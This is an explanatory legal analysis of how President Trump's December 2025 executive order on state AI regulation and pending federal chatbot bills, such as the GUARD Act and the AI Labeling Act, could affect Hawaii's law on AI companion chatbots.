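On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that sought to limit state regulation of AI. The order directed the US Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with such laws.

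The order does not invalidate Hawaii's Act, because only an act of Congress or a valid regulation made under one can preempt (override) state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that the Act is unlawful, for example because it interferes with interstate commerce. That argument looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's standards for pork sold in the state even though most of the cost fell on out-of-state farmers.

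The order directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but exempt otherwise lawful child safety protections. This exemption applies to the proposed law and does not expressly prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law.

Even a broad exception for child safety might save only part of the Act. The notices and limits for known minors would clearly qualify, but the suicide protocol, the ban on claims to provide therapy and the measures against violence protect users of every age. Hawaii could point out that the legislature's findings are mostly about minors. The federal government could reply that the exception covers only protections for children, whatever the legislature's motive.

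The order singled out state laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs. The Act does not fit this description well, because its notices are true and a companion's claim to be human is false. The order also targeted reporting rules that violate the First Amendment, so the Act's annual reporting requirement is more plausibly at risk.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had considered a broader restriction before Trump signed the order. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove that provision, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed later that year. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted a general ban on state AI laws.

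A federal law on chatbots could also affect the Act. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would have banned AI companions for minors, required age verification, and made chatbots disclose every thirty minutes that they were not human. Such a law would make much of Hawaii's protections for minors redundant, and its age checks would conflict with the Hawaii legislature's wish to avoid collecting identity documents. A complete ban for minors would also face a harder First Amendment test than most of Hawaii's rules, because it would block teenagers' harmless conversations as well as harmful ones.

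In 2023, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Senator John Kennedy introduced the AI Labeling Act, a federal bill that would have required clear disclosures on AI-generated content and from chatbots. That version lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025. A similar federal law would overlap with Hawaii's disclosure duties but would not replace the state's suicide protocol or its limits on sexual content.

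The effect of any federal bill on Hawaii's law would depend heavily on the bill's preemption clause. If Congress set only a minimum standard, operators would have to follow both laws. If it barred states from regulating the same subjects, a weaker federal notice requirement could displace Hawaii's. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.
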